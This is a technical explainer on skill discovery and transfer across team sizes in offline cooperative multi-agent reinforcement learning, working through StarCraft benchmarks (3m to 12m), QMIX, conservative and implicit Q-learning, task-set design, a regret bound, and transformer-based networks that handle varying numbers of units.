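# Skill Discovery for Transfer Across Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

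## Tasks, teams and skills: what the learner is given and must produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize total reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and share a single reward. Intended uses include warehouse robots, traffic networks and cloud computing, though most experiments take place in simulators and games.

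A team trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning usually masters a single task, with a fixed number of agents and a fixed set of opponents. If a teammate is added, the policy may be useless. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Few is More* that most methods that learn from recorded data then need fresh data and a new policy. Skill discovery aims to avoid this retraining. The learner looks for patterns of behaviour, or skills, that recur across a few training tasks, and the agents recombine those skills in new tasks. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer if it works without further training.

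### Three marines, then twelve

Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles built on the strategy game StarCraft II and introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). SMAC keeps the full game's control of units in combat but drops its economy and army-building. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learners. The score is the win rate, the share of battles won.

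A SMAC map is usually named after its units, with m for marines, s for stalkers and z for zealots. If the name lists one army, both sides have the same units, so 3m is three marines against three, and 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each side. If it lists two armies, the learners' army comes first, so in 5m_vs_6m, or 5m6m for short, five marines face six. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on the benchmark's successor, notes that the extra enemy often makes such maps harder. A few maps have nicknames, such as corridor, where six zealots must block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

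Researchers studying transfer need series of battles that differ mainly in size, so they use many maps outside the fourteen that Samvelyan and colleagues published, including 3m and 12m (twelve marines a side). These two maps make a good running example because Wang and colleagues tested transfer from 3m to 12m. From records of 3m, their agents learned two skills, which the researchers labelled "retreat" and "attack". In 12m, the marines retreated when their health was low and attacked otherwise.

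Team size affects transfer whether the number of agents grows or shrinks. Wang and colleagues also trained an advanced offline algorithm without skills on a task with ten agents and tested it on tasks with fewer. It did poorly, although the smaller tasks look easier.

### What a task is, formally

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Papers differ a little in which elements they list. A full version is the tuple $\langle N, S, A, O, F, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

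| Element | Meaning | In 3m | In 12m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | the agents | 3 marines | 12 marines |
| $S$ | the possible true states of the environment | positions, health and so on of 6 units | the same for 24 units |
| $A$ | the actions open to one agent | 9 | 18 |
| $O$ | the observations an agent can receive | up to 2 teammates and 3 enemies | up to 11 teammates and 12 enemies |
| $F$ | the rule that fixes what each agent observes in a given state | units within a radius of 9 | the same rule |
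| $P$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | the game engine and the scripted enemy | the same engine and script |
| $R$ | the reward, shared by the whole team | damage dealt, kills, a bonus for winning | the same kinds of event |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.99 in the original experiments | a choice of the experimenter |

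In SMAC, a marine can move in four directions, stop, do nothing (the only choice for a dead unit) or attack one particular enemy, so each additional enemy adds an action. A joint action is one choice for each agent. The number of possible joint actions grows from at most $9^3 = 729$ in 3m to $18^{12}$, more than a thousand trillion, in 12m, though the rules exclude many of them at any moment because a marine can attack only enemies within a radius of six.

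The tasks are partially observable, so a marine that cannot see a teammate cannot tell whether the teammate is far away or dead. Each agent $i$ therefore chooses its actions based on its history $\tau_i$, the sequence of its past observations and actions, using a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$. The team aims for a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

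Transfer needs a family of such tasks. Wang and colleagues write the family as a set $\mathbb{T}$ and give each task $m$ its own agents, states, actions, transitions and reward. The objective is the expected return averaged over the family:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\mathbb{T}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_m(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action at step $t$ and $T$ the length of the battle. The learner receives data from a subset of tasks only, the source tasks. The rest are the unseen tasks. As written, $J$ averages over both, so a policy could earn a respectable score on the source tasks alone; the test of transfer is the return on the unseen ones. Return is also an imperfect stand-in for victory. A team can collect a good deal of reward for damage and still lose every battle, which is a reason to report win rates.

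The formula does not specify which tasks belong together, and that choice matters a great deal. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) requires the tasks in a set to have the same unit types, though the number of units can vary. The marine tasks 3m, 5m6m and 12m therefore form a family, while 2s3z, which has other unit types, falls outside it. Even within a family, a tactic that works at one team size may fail at another. Samvelyan and colleagues describe focus fire, in which units shoot one enemy together until it dies, and its failure mode, overkill, in which they deal more damage than they need to kill it. Twelve marines firing at one target are more likely to overkill than three.

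Changing the task is a different problem from changing the partners. In ad hoc teamwork, the task stays fixed and an agent must cooperate with teammates that the designer does not control, for example one trained marine in 3m beside two marines from another laboratory. In the move from 3m to 12m, the designer controls all twelve marines, which can run copies of one network, so their conventions match. But the sets $N$, $S$, $A$ and $O$ all change. An ordinary neural network with the nine outputs needed for 3m has no output for attacking a twelfth enemy.

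### Training together, acting alone

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history during training, since a simulator can provide them. At run time each agent acts only on its own history, because a marine in battle has only its own view. SMAC's rules allow centralised training and require decentralised execution at test time.

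The arrangement is still the default in 2026, but Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it is the wrong default where an operator already monitors the whole team, as in a warehouse. When goals shift or a bottleneck appears, decentralised agents have no channel through which to realign, and more training cannot create one. Lee and colleagues propose that a central coordinator occasionally send each agent a high-level signal, such as a skill or a role. They still accept the older arrangement where agents interact weakly or communication is unreliable. The arrangement also complicates skill discovery, because an encoder with access to the full state can assign a marine a skill during training, but in battle the marine has to infer that skill from its own view. Researchers call training an agent to make this inference local-global alignment.

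The agents must learn individual behaviour from one shared reward. Many methods learn a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action now and acting well afterwards. For a team, the natural choice is a joint value $Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a})$ over all agents' histories and actions, but this has up to 729 entries per situation in 3m and an unmanageable number in 12m. A marine also cannot use it to choose an action on its own. Each marine could instead learn a private Q-function and ignore the others, but its teammates' behaviour would keep changing as they learned, which would confound its own learning.

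Value decomposition sits between these extremes: it builds the joint value out of individual ones. The simplest version, the value decomposition network, adds them up. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, allows any combination in which the joint value never falls when one agent's own value rises:

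$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Under this condition, if every marine picks the action with the highest value on its own list, the team picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Finding the best joint action takes three searches through nine actions in 3m and twelve searches through eighteen actions in 12m. A small "mixing" network computes $f_s$. Other networks generate its weights from the full state, and the weights cannot be negative, which enforces the condition. After training, the designers can discard the mixing network because each agent needs only its own $Q_i$.

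Rashid and colleagues use a two-player game to show which payoffs the condition prevents QMIX from representing. Each player chooses A or B. Suppose the payoff is 0 if both choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. B is then better for each player whatever the other does, and QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly, although a plain sum of the players' values cannot because 0 + 8 does not equal 1 + 1. If the payoff for both choosing A is 2 instead, each player's better choice depends on what the other is doing at that moment, and no combination that obeys the condition can reproduce the payoffs. Battles contain choices like this, such as stepping forward only if a neighbour does too. QMIX is useful despite this restriction. In the 2019 SMAC tests, it had the highest overall win rate of the methods compared and passed 95% on all five easy maps, and Wang and colleagues still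 build on it.

### Learning from a fixed record

Transfer research has increasingly moved to offline learning, in which the learner trains on recorded data without acting in the environment. Trial and error may be expensive or dangerous for a robot fleet or a power grid, but records of past operation already exist. The simplest way to use these records is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. The policy's performance therefore depends heavily on how good the copied players are.

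Q-learning can in principle do better than the recorded behaviour, but offline it tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains. To update the value of an action, the algorithm adds the reward received to the highest value available in the next situation. That maximum includes actions that nobody in the record took there, and the network's values for them are guesses. Some guesses are too high, the maximum selects those, and the error spreads back to earlier steps. An offline learner can't correct the error by trying the overrated action and seeing the poor result. The problem is worse for teams, because the data can cover only a small fraction of the joint actions.

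Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, one of two standard remedies, adds the term $\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)])$ to the training loss. This term pushes down the values of actions that the learner's current policy $\mu$ is likely to choose and pushes up the values of actions in the data $D$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value stays below its true value with high probability, so the learner tends to err on the side of caution.

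Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*) never evaluates an unrecorded action. It sets the value of a situation at an upper expectile of the values of the recorded actions, an average that, at a setting of 0.9, penalizes guessing too low nine times as heavily as guessing too high. The policy then copies the recorded actions, giving much more weight to those whose value exceeds that average.

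Both methods remain in use. Wang and colleagues apply the conservative penalty to teams, Liu and colleagues train their value network with the implicit loss, and the 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches the implicit method as proof that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions. But Wang and colleagues report that more conservatism on the source task usually means poorer generalisation to unseen tasks. The example suggests why. Of the eighteen actions a marine has in 12m, nine are attacks on enemies that do not exist in 3m. Data from 3m contain no direct information about those attacks, so whatever transfers must be more abstract than the numbered action.

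### Skills, options and roles

A skill is one candidate for that level. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill as a policy that is conditioned on a hidden code and changes the state of the environment in a consistent way. The policy for agent $i$ is written $\pi(a_i \mid \tau_i, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the agent's code. Each code produces a different pattern of behaviour. Work on transfer often uses "skill" for the code itself, which may be an entry from a short list or a vector of continuous numbers. An upper-level coordination policy picks a code for each agent.

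For example, the coordination policy selects the retreat code once an agent's health is low, and the skill-conditioned policy turns that code into movements away from the enemy. A skill can cover several actions. Wang and colleagues found that "attack" included both firing and advancing, presumably depending on whether an enemy was in range. This flexibility makes it plausible that the skill would transfer to 12m, where "attack" still has a meaning but "attack enemy number three" may be a poor choice.

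Nothing so far fixes how long a skill lasts, and an agent may select a new code at every step. Options add timing. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. "Retreat until no enemy is in range" fits this definition because the current state is enough to decide when to stop. "Retreat for five steps" does not fit, because the state doesn't record when the retreat began. Sutton and colleagues cover such cases with semi-Markov options, whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option started. A skill held for a fixed number of steps, a common design in later work, is a semi-Markov option.

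A role is an agent's part in the team's division of labour. For example, one marine may draw enemy fire while the others shoot, a role that makes sense only because the others are shooting. That marine may use several skills, such as stepping forward, dodging and falling back, and a teammate can take over the role when its health runs low. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2024) describes role-based methods, such as ROMA and RODE, as sorting agents into groups with similar responsibilities, where the members of a group share one policy and so behave alike. Mathematically, a role can look just like a skill, since both can be a code that the policy takes as input, but a role depends on what teammates are doing, whereas a skill such as retreating means the same for a marine on its own.

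These team-level ideas grew out of work on single agents. Sutton and colleagues' options could be designed by hand, such as one for docking a robot with its charger. DIAYN, by Eysenbach and colleagues, needs neither a designer nor a task reward. It draws a random code for each episode and rewards the agent for visiting states from which a second network can guess the code, while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run, hop and flip. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) also favoured skills whose effect on the next state is easy to predict. In the same year, Yang and colleagues applied skill discovery to teams, using a higher-level QMIX agent to choose among DIAYN skills. However, skills learned one agent at a time leave out coordination, and Chen and colleagues find skills for a whole team too inflexible. Their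 method therefore extracts skills for subgroups of any size, such as the two or three football players who combine in a pass and a cut. Most of this work let agents practise in the environment, but ODIS, the method of *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data*, learns skills from fixed records of several tasks. In the same setting, Liu and colleagues split the code into a common skill meant to serve every task and a task-specific skill that captures what is particular to one.

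## Choosing the training tasks and the recorded data

An offline learner never acts in its source tasks, so it can transfer only what it learns from recordings of them. Before skill discovery begins, someone has to choose which tasks to include and whose play to record.

### Three sets of battles

Most offline work on transfer between team sizes uses three sets of SMAC battles. They come from *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data*, the 2023 paper on the ODIS method, whose researchers added maps of their own to SMAC. LAMDA-RL's *ODIS*, the public code repository, holds the maps and links to the recordings. Each set has three source tasks:

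| Task set | Source tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Marine-Easy | 3m, 5m, 10m | 4m, 6m, 7m, 8m, 9m, 11m, 12m |
| Marine-Hard | 3m, 5m6m, 9m10m | 4m, 5m, 10m, 12m, 7m8m, 8m9m, 10m11m, 10m12m, 13m15m |
| Stalker-Zealot | 2s3z, 2s4z, 3s5z | one stalker with 3 to 5 zealots, two stalkers with 5, three stalkers with 3 or 4, and four stalkers with 3 to 6 (ten tasks) |

Marine-Easy mostly tests interpolation, since five of its seven unseen tasks fall between the smallest and largest source tasks. Here a team transfers to 12m from 10m, which is a much shorter step than from 3m.

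In Marine-Hard, the enemy has at most one extra marine in the source tasks, but two in 10m12m and 13m15m. Win rates fall sharply with the second extra marine. After training on the best data, Liu and colleagues' agents won 86.3% of their battles in 10m11m, 14.5% in 10m12m and 1.3% in 13m15m. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) introduced a newer network for the same sets, and its win rates fell similarly, from 87.5% to 5.6% and 0.6%.

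Within a set, only the unit counts change. Stalker-Zealot mixes two unit types, but every source task already contains both. The opponent and the goal stay the same throughout. High scores therefore show that agents can cope with new numbers of familiar units, but they provide little evidence about whether a skill learned by marines would help stalkers.

Liu and colleagues built a different family of tasks by dividing the joints of a simulated running robot among six agents and making each new task by disabling one joint. Their agents trained on the intact robot and four such faults, and were tested on two new ones, a disabled back shin and a disabled front foot. SMACv2 has more random battles than SMAC and more varied interactions between units. On SMACv2, Jeon and colleagues averaged a 30% win rate on unseen tasks, against 64% on the three original SMAC sets. Their win rate on source tasks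 fell even further, from 78% to 31%, which is only one point above the rate on unseen tasks. The main difficulty on SMACv2 is therefore learning the training tasks, rather than transferring to new ones.

### Four grades of recording

Each source task comes with four datasets of different quality. The expert dataset contains 2,000 battles played by a QMIX team after two million training steps in the simulator. The medium dataset contains 2,000 battles played by a weaker QMIX team with half the expert's win rate. LAMDA-RL's script trains this weaker team until it reaches a chosen win rate, then starts recording. The medium-expert dataset combines the medium and expert datasets. The medium-replay dataset is the medium team's replay buffer, which stores the battles it fought while learning and so contains a lot of poor play.

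Liu and colleagues list what the datasets contain:

| Source task | Win rate, expert data | Win rate, medium data | Battles in medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% | 54% | 3,603 |
| 5m | 99% | 74% | 711 |
| 10m | 99% | 54% | 571 |
| 5m6m | 72% | 28% | 32,607 |
| 9m10m | 94% | 41% | 13,731 |
| 2s3z | 96% | 45% | 4,505 |
| 2s4z | 95% | 50% | 6,172 |
| 3s5z | 95% | 31% | 11,528 |

The labels cover a wide range of win rates. A "medium" team wins three in four battles in 5m but fewer than one in three in 3s5z. The largest replay buffer is 57 times the size of the smallest, presumably because QMIX took much longer to reach its medium win rate in 5m6m than in 10m.

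Data quality can matter more than the method. On Stalker-Zealot, Jeon and colleagues' network averaged 75% with expert data, 69% with medium-expert, 38% with medium and 24% with medium-replay. The gap between its best and worst results was about 50 points, while its lead over Liu and colleagues' method with expert data was nine. Agents trained on mediocre recordings can still outperform the recorded team. The team in the medium data for 5m6m wins 28% of the time, and Jeon and colleagues' agents won 50% there after training on medium data.

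All four datasets depend on first training QMIX in a simulator. The operator of a real robot fleet would have only unlabelled records of whatever the old controllers did.

### More tasks or more recordings

Since the ODIS task sets always have three source tasks, results on them can't show what a fourth or an eighth would add. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number directly. Their study, mostly the work of the AI company InstaDeep, covers 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks in four environments:

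| Environment | What the agents do | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | robots fetch shelves in a warehouse without colliding | 8, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, with 16 to 32 robots |
| LBF (Level-Based Foraging) | agents of different levels join forces to collect food | 5, with 2 to 5 agents | 4, with 3 to 8 agents |
| Connector | each agent draws a path to its target, and paths block other agents | 10, with 3 to 13 agents | 11, with 18 to 45 agents |
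| SMAX | marines fight in a simplified version of SMAC | 5, with 3 to 10 marines | 7, with 4 to 13 marines |

In RWARE and Connector every test team is larger than any training team, which makes for a sterner test than Marine-Easy.

The researchers trained three sequence models. A sequence model chooses the team's joint action one agent at a time, much as a language model writes one word after another:

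$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

The third robot's choice therefore depends on the histories of all the robots and on what the first two have just chosen. All three models share one network design, Sable, with padding in place of absent agents, but they differ in their training loss. BC-Sable clones the recorded behaviour, CQL-Sable adds the conservative penalty, and Oryx uses implicit constraint Q-learning, which likewise avoids relying on value estimates for unrecorded actions.

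For each task, the recordings came from an online Sable agent at regular intervals during its training, so they range from unskilled early play to skilled late play. Hidaoui and colleagues trained each model on one task, on two, and so on up to the full training set, and always tested it on the same tasks. They ran every configuration with three random seeds. A score of 1 means the model collected as much reward on a task as the online agent trained on it.

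Models that had seen a single task did well on that task and poorly elsewhere. Adding training tasks raised scores on unseen tasks in all four environments. The table gives the largest gain over single-task training, averaged over the three models, and each model's test score after training on the full set:

| Environment | Gain from more tasks | Oryx | CQL-Sable | BC-Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
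| RWARE | 5.4 times | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| LBF | 1.3 times | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Connector | 2.9 times | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SMAX | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

A large ratio does not imply a high final score. The gain is largest in RWARE because the single-task models did so badly there, yet two of the three models have their lowest final score in that environment. One of the two reinforcement learning methods comes first in every environment, but not always the same one, and CQL-Sable scores far below behaviour cloning in LBF and Connector. The researchers' claim that their models consistently outperform cloning therefore needs qualifying. Hidaoui and colleagues suspect that the data for those two easy environments contain too much expert play for conservative Q-learning to benefit.

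Extra recordings of the same tasks helped much less. On RWARE, the researchers enlarged the datasets about fivefold, for example from 7.5 million to 37.4 million steps in the smallest warehouse with two robots. Scores on the training tasks rose, while scores on the test tasks levelled off.

In RWARE, where models ranged from 116,000 to 13 million parameters, scores on both training and test tasks rose consistently with network size up to 6.2 million parameters. In the three easier environments, scores stopped improving at smaller sizes. Earlier work with Oryx on single tasks found that the smallest of these widths worked best, so larger networks seem to help when the tasks are more varied. The main experiment also hints at this. With the network size fixed, RWARE training scores fell as tasks were added, even while test scores rose.

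It is less clear that variety itself was responsible. A longer list of training tasks usually also contains one that resembles the test task more closely, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Evidence from SMACv2 points towards resemblance. In *MARL-GPT*, a 2026 paper on a single large model for many multi-agent tasks, models trained only on five-agent battles had difficulty with battles of seven and ten agents a side. The paper reports generalisation to larger teams when the training data include similar team sizes.

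Hidaoui and colleagues' sequence models are centralised. Every action depends on all agents' histories, which SMAC's rules forbid at test time, and the researchers leave decentralised algorithms to future work. The models also infer the task from the observations and the number of agents, and a marine that sees only its own surroundings would have less information for this. The researchers discuss ODIS and Liu and colleagues' method but ran no skill-based method, so their study doesn't test whether skills reduce the number of tasks a learner needs, as Wang and colleagues claim theirs do.

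### A bound on the loss in an unseen task

Hidaoui and colleagues back the experiments with a theorem about regret, the gap between the return of the best possible policy on a task and the return of the trained one. Write $J_z(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $z$, $\pi_z^*$ for the best policy on that task, $\pi_\theta$ for the trained policy and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training tasks. Then

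$$J_z(\pi_z^*) - J_z(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \cdot \min_i d(z_i, z).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training error, defined as the largest regret on any training task, and $d$ is the distance between two tasks. The constant $L$ comes from a smoothness assumption that the return of any one policy differs by at most $L \cdot d$ between tasks a distance $d$ apart.

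The proof compares the trained policy with the best policy for the unseen task through their returns on the nearest training task. The best policy's return drops by at most $L \cdot d$ when it moves from the unseen task to the training task. On the training task, the trained policy's return is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ below that of any other policy. Moving the trained policy to the unseen task lowers its return by at most another $L \cdot d$. The bound is the sum of these three losses.

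Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, the training error is 0.1, $L$ is 1 and the nearest training task is at a distance of 0.3. The regret is then at most $0.1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, which is a weak guarantee. Adding a training task at a distance of 0.1 lowers the limit to $0.1 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. If the training error doubles to 0.2 because the same network has to learn more tasks, the limit is 0.4, still well below 0.7. A larger network could bring the training error back down to 0.1, but neither a larger network nor more recordings of the old tasks would reduce the distance.

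The formula uses only the nearest training task, so a policy gets no credit for combining a retreat from one task with an attack from another, even though skill discovery is meant to make such combinations possible.

The smoothness assumption is the weak point, and Hidaoui and colleagues warn that it may fail where tasks change abruptly in structure. This seems to happen in Marine-Hard. The enemy gains only one marine between 10m11m and 10m12m, but the win rate of Liu and colleagues' agents drops by 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. If distance is measured in marines, $L$ must be at least 0.72. The regret bound for a task one marine away is then at least 1.44, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 1.

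The smoothness assumption can be kept by using a stricter distance between tasks. The researchers propose the largest difference, over all situations and actions, in the reward and in the probabilities of what happens next. Smoothness then holds automatically, but an abrupt change between tasks becomes a large distance. The theorem also requires all tasks to share their starting conditions, or else the difference must be counted as part of the distance. A 3m battle always starts with six marines on the field and a 12m battle with 24, so this part of the distance is as large as it can be. The theorem gives a good reason to add nearby tasks, but it can't be used to predict a win rate in 12m.

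### Assembling a training set

Nobody can compute the strict distance for a real environment, so Hidaoui and colleagues use a stand-in that needs no training at all. They describe each task with two numbers, such as allies and enemies in SMAX or shelves and robots in RWARE. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and measure how far each test task lies from the nearest training task. The same recipe is easy to apply to Marine-Hard, where allies run from 3 to 13 and enemies from 3 to 15. Set beside Liu and colleagues' win rates with expert data, the distances come out as follows:

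| Unseen task | Nearest source task | Distance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m | 5m6m | 0.08 | 99% |
| 10m | 9m10m | 0.10 | 98% |
| 4m | 3m | 0.13 | 99% |
| 10m11m | 9m10m | 0.13 | 86% |
| 8m9m | 9m10m | 0.13 | 47% |
| 10m12m | 9m10m | 0.19 | 15% |
| 7m8m | 5m6m or 9m10m | 0.26 | 35% |
| 12m | 9m10m | 0.34 | 76% |
| 13m15m | 9m10m | 0.58 | 1% |

The measure correctly flags 13m15m as badly covered. But it rates 10m12m as closer to the training data than 12m, and the agents do far worse on 10m12m. Some of that difference is due to difficulty, since even the expert QMIX team won only 72% of its battles in 5m6m. The rest is probably because the descriptor omits the deficit in marines, which is two in 10m12m and at most one in the source tasks. Adding the deficit to the descriptor as a third number would reveal this gap in coverage before any training run.

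Comparing environments also shows that coverage is a rough measure. Hidaoui and colleagues calculated that coverage grew fastest in LBF and SMAX as they added tasks and levelled off early in Connector. Yet LBF gained least from the extra tasks, and Connector gained more than twice as much as LBF. Coverage takes little compute to measure and can reveal holes in a training set, so long as the descriptor includes whatever changes the tactics. Adding tasks that are far from all the tasks of interest may even do harm. Hidaoui and colleagues cite single-agent work in which indiscriminately pooling data from very different tasks lowered performance.

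Pooling the recordings from all tasks would let the largest dataset dominate training. In Marine-Hard's medium-replay data, 65% of the battles come from 5m6m and 7% from 3m. Hidaoui and colleagues instead give each task an equal share of every batch, the group of samples used for one update of the network. With 480 samples per batch and RWARE's eight training tasks, each task supplies 60. When they drew each batch from one randomly chosen task instead, test scores fell by about 37%. Random choice also weights the tasks equally in the long run, so this result supports mixing tasks within each update but doesn't measure the harm from unequally sized datasets. Among skill-based methods, Wang and colleagues add up the losses of all source tasks before each update, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm picks one task at a time and uses the others only for contrast.

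Rewards also differ in scale from task to task, so errors on a high-scoring task can outweigh errors on the others. To address this, Hidaoui and colleagues train the value function to classify values into 51 bins rather than predict a single number. This raised Oryx's test scores on RWARE by about 8% but made little difference to CQL-Sable.

The same study compared recordings from the last third of the online agent's training on RWARE with recordings from the first two-thirds. The late, skilful recordings improved scores on the training tasks but only marginally improved scores on the test tasks. The early recordings gave the worst results on both. Hidaoui and colleagues recommend recording mostly good play, with a small share of bad play as negative examples. The comparison supports using mostly good play better than it supports adding a small share of bad play, because it doesn't establish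 how large that share should be. For a fixed recording budget, recording good play on one more well-chosen task seems more useful than recording another million steps on the existing tasks.

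## Building a network that works for any team size

In 3m, a marine's observation is a list of 30 numbers. Four show which directions are open, one is the marine's own health, and the remaining 25 describe the other five units, with five numbers each. For an enemy, these five are whether it is in range, its distance, its horizontal and vertical offsets, and its health. In 12m the list has 120 numbers, so an ordinary network trained on 3m cannot accept it as input.

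The first layer of such a network has one weight for each pair of input and hidden unit. With 64 hidden units, that is 1,920 weights in 3m and 7,680 in 12m, so the 3m network lacks 5,760 of the weights needed in 12m. The last layer has the same problem, because SMAC gives each enemy its own attack action. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that QMIX fixes the number of units in the game in three places: the input to each agent's network, the input to the network that generates the mixing weights, and the number of individual values the mixing network combines.

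### One token per unit

Most later work on transfer takes its solution from *UPDeT* (2021). UPDeT is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it accepts a list of any length. Its list contains the units in a marine's observation instead of pieces of text.

The network cuts the observation into one piece per unit. In 3m, the 30 numbers become six pieces of five, one each for the marine itself (its health and the four directions), its two allies and the three enemies. The network turns each piece $o_j$ into a token, a longer vector of fixed length, by computing $e_j = W o_j + b$ with a learned matrix $W$ and a learned vector $b$. The version that Jeon and colleagues describe has one such pair for the marine itself, one for all allies and one for all enemies. Every enemy goes through the same matrix, so adding enemies requires no new weights. An extra history token carries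 over a result from the previous step, since a single observation doesn't show what happened earlier.

Next comes attention, through which each token takes in information from the others. Three more learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The new tokens are

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The marine's own token in 3m has seven scores, one for each token including itself. The softmax turns them into seven positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new content is the average of the seven values under those weights. A feed-forward block, a small network of two layers, then processes each token separately,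 with the same weights for all of them.

Finally, the network reads the action values off the tokens. The marine's own token gives six, for the actions other than attacks. Each enemy's token gives one, for attacking that enemy. The output at the history position becomes the next step's history token. The table compares the two maps for tokens of 64 numbers:

| | 3m | 12m |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (own, allies, enemies, history) | 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1 + 11 + 12 + 1 = 25 |
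| Attention weights computed for one observation | 49 | 625 |
| Action values | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Learned parameters that make tokens | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Learned parameters that make queries, keys and values | 12,288 | 12,288 |

Pairing each attack with the token of its target also lets data from 3m train the nine attacks that exist only in 12m, because UPDeT uses the same weights to compute each attack value from the target's position and health. A transformer without the pairing lacks this benefit, and in *UPDeT*'s own tests it did worse than an ordinary recurrent network.

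The network can handle different numbers of units, but not different types. Stalkers and zealots have shields as well as health, and on mixed maps each piece also includes the unit's type. The pieces are then longer than five numbers, so the matrices for marines do not fit. The public code, *Official Implementation of UPDeT*, supports battles between marines. For other units, users must edit the transformer's settings and the function that builds its input.

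Unchanged network weights also don't guarantee unchanged behaviour. Suppose the marine's own token gives one wounded enemy a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0. In 3m, that enemy receives an attention weight of $e^2/(e^2+6) = 0.55$. In 12m, the same scores give it a weight of $e^2/(e^2+24) = 0.24$, because the total is spread over 24 other tokens instead of six. The wounded enemy therefore has less than half as much influence on the marine's token. Larger scores would make up for this, but small battles hardly require them.

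The design is still standard in 2026. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2026) uses it for tasks that arrive one after another, and adds a recurrent network after the transformer to keep track of earlier steps.

### Mixing the values of any number of agents

The mixing network runs only during training, so it never has to handle the new team in zero-shot transfer. It must still accept different team sizes, because a single training run on Marine-Hard includes teams of three, five and nine agents.

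Iqbal and colleagues generate the mixing weights with attention over the full state. Each agent has one query, which produces one row of 32 weights, so the first weight matrix is 3 by 32 with three agents and 12 by 32 with twelve. The mixer's other parameters must stay the same size for any number of agents, so the network averages over the agents to produce them.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, use a simpler formula, which Jeon and colleagues later adopted:

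$$Q_{tot} = c(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h(s) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_{i,h}(s)\, Q_i.$$

Here $h$ indexes the four attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. Each head compares the full state with each agent's own features, such as its position, and a softmax turns the results into weights $\lambda_{i,h}$ that add up to 1 over the agents. If three marines have values of 4, 6 and 8 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the head's result is the weighted average, 5.5. The factor $w_h$ rescales that average, and $c(s)$ adds a baseline that depends on the state.

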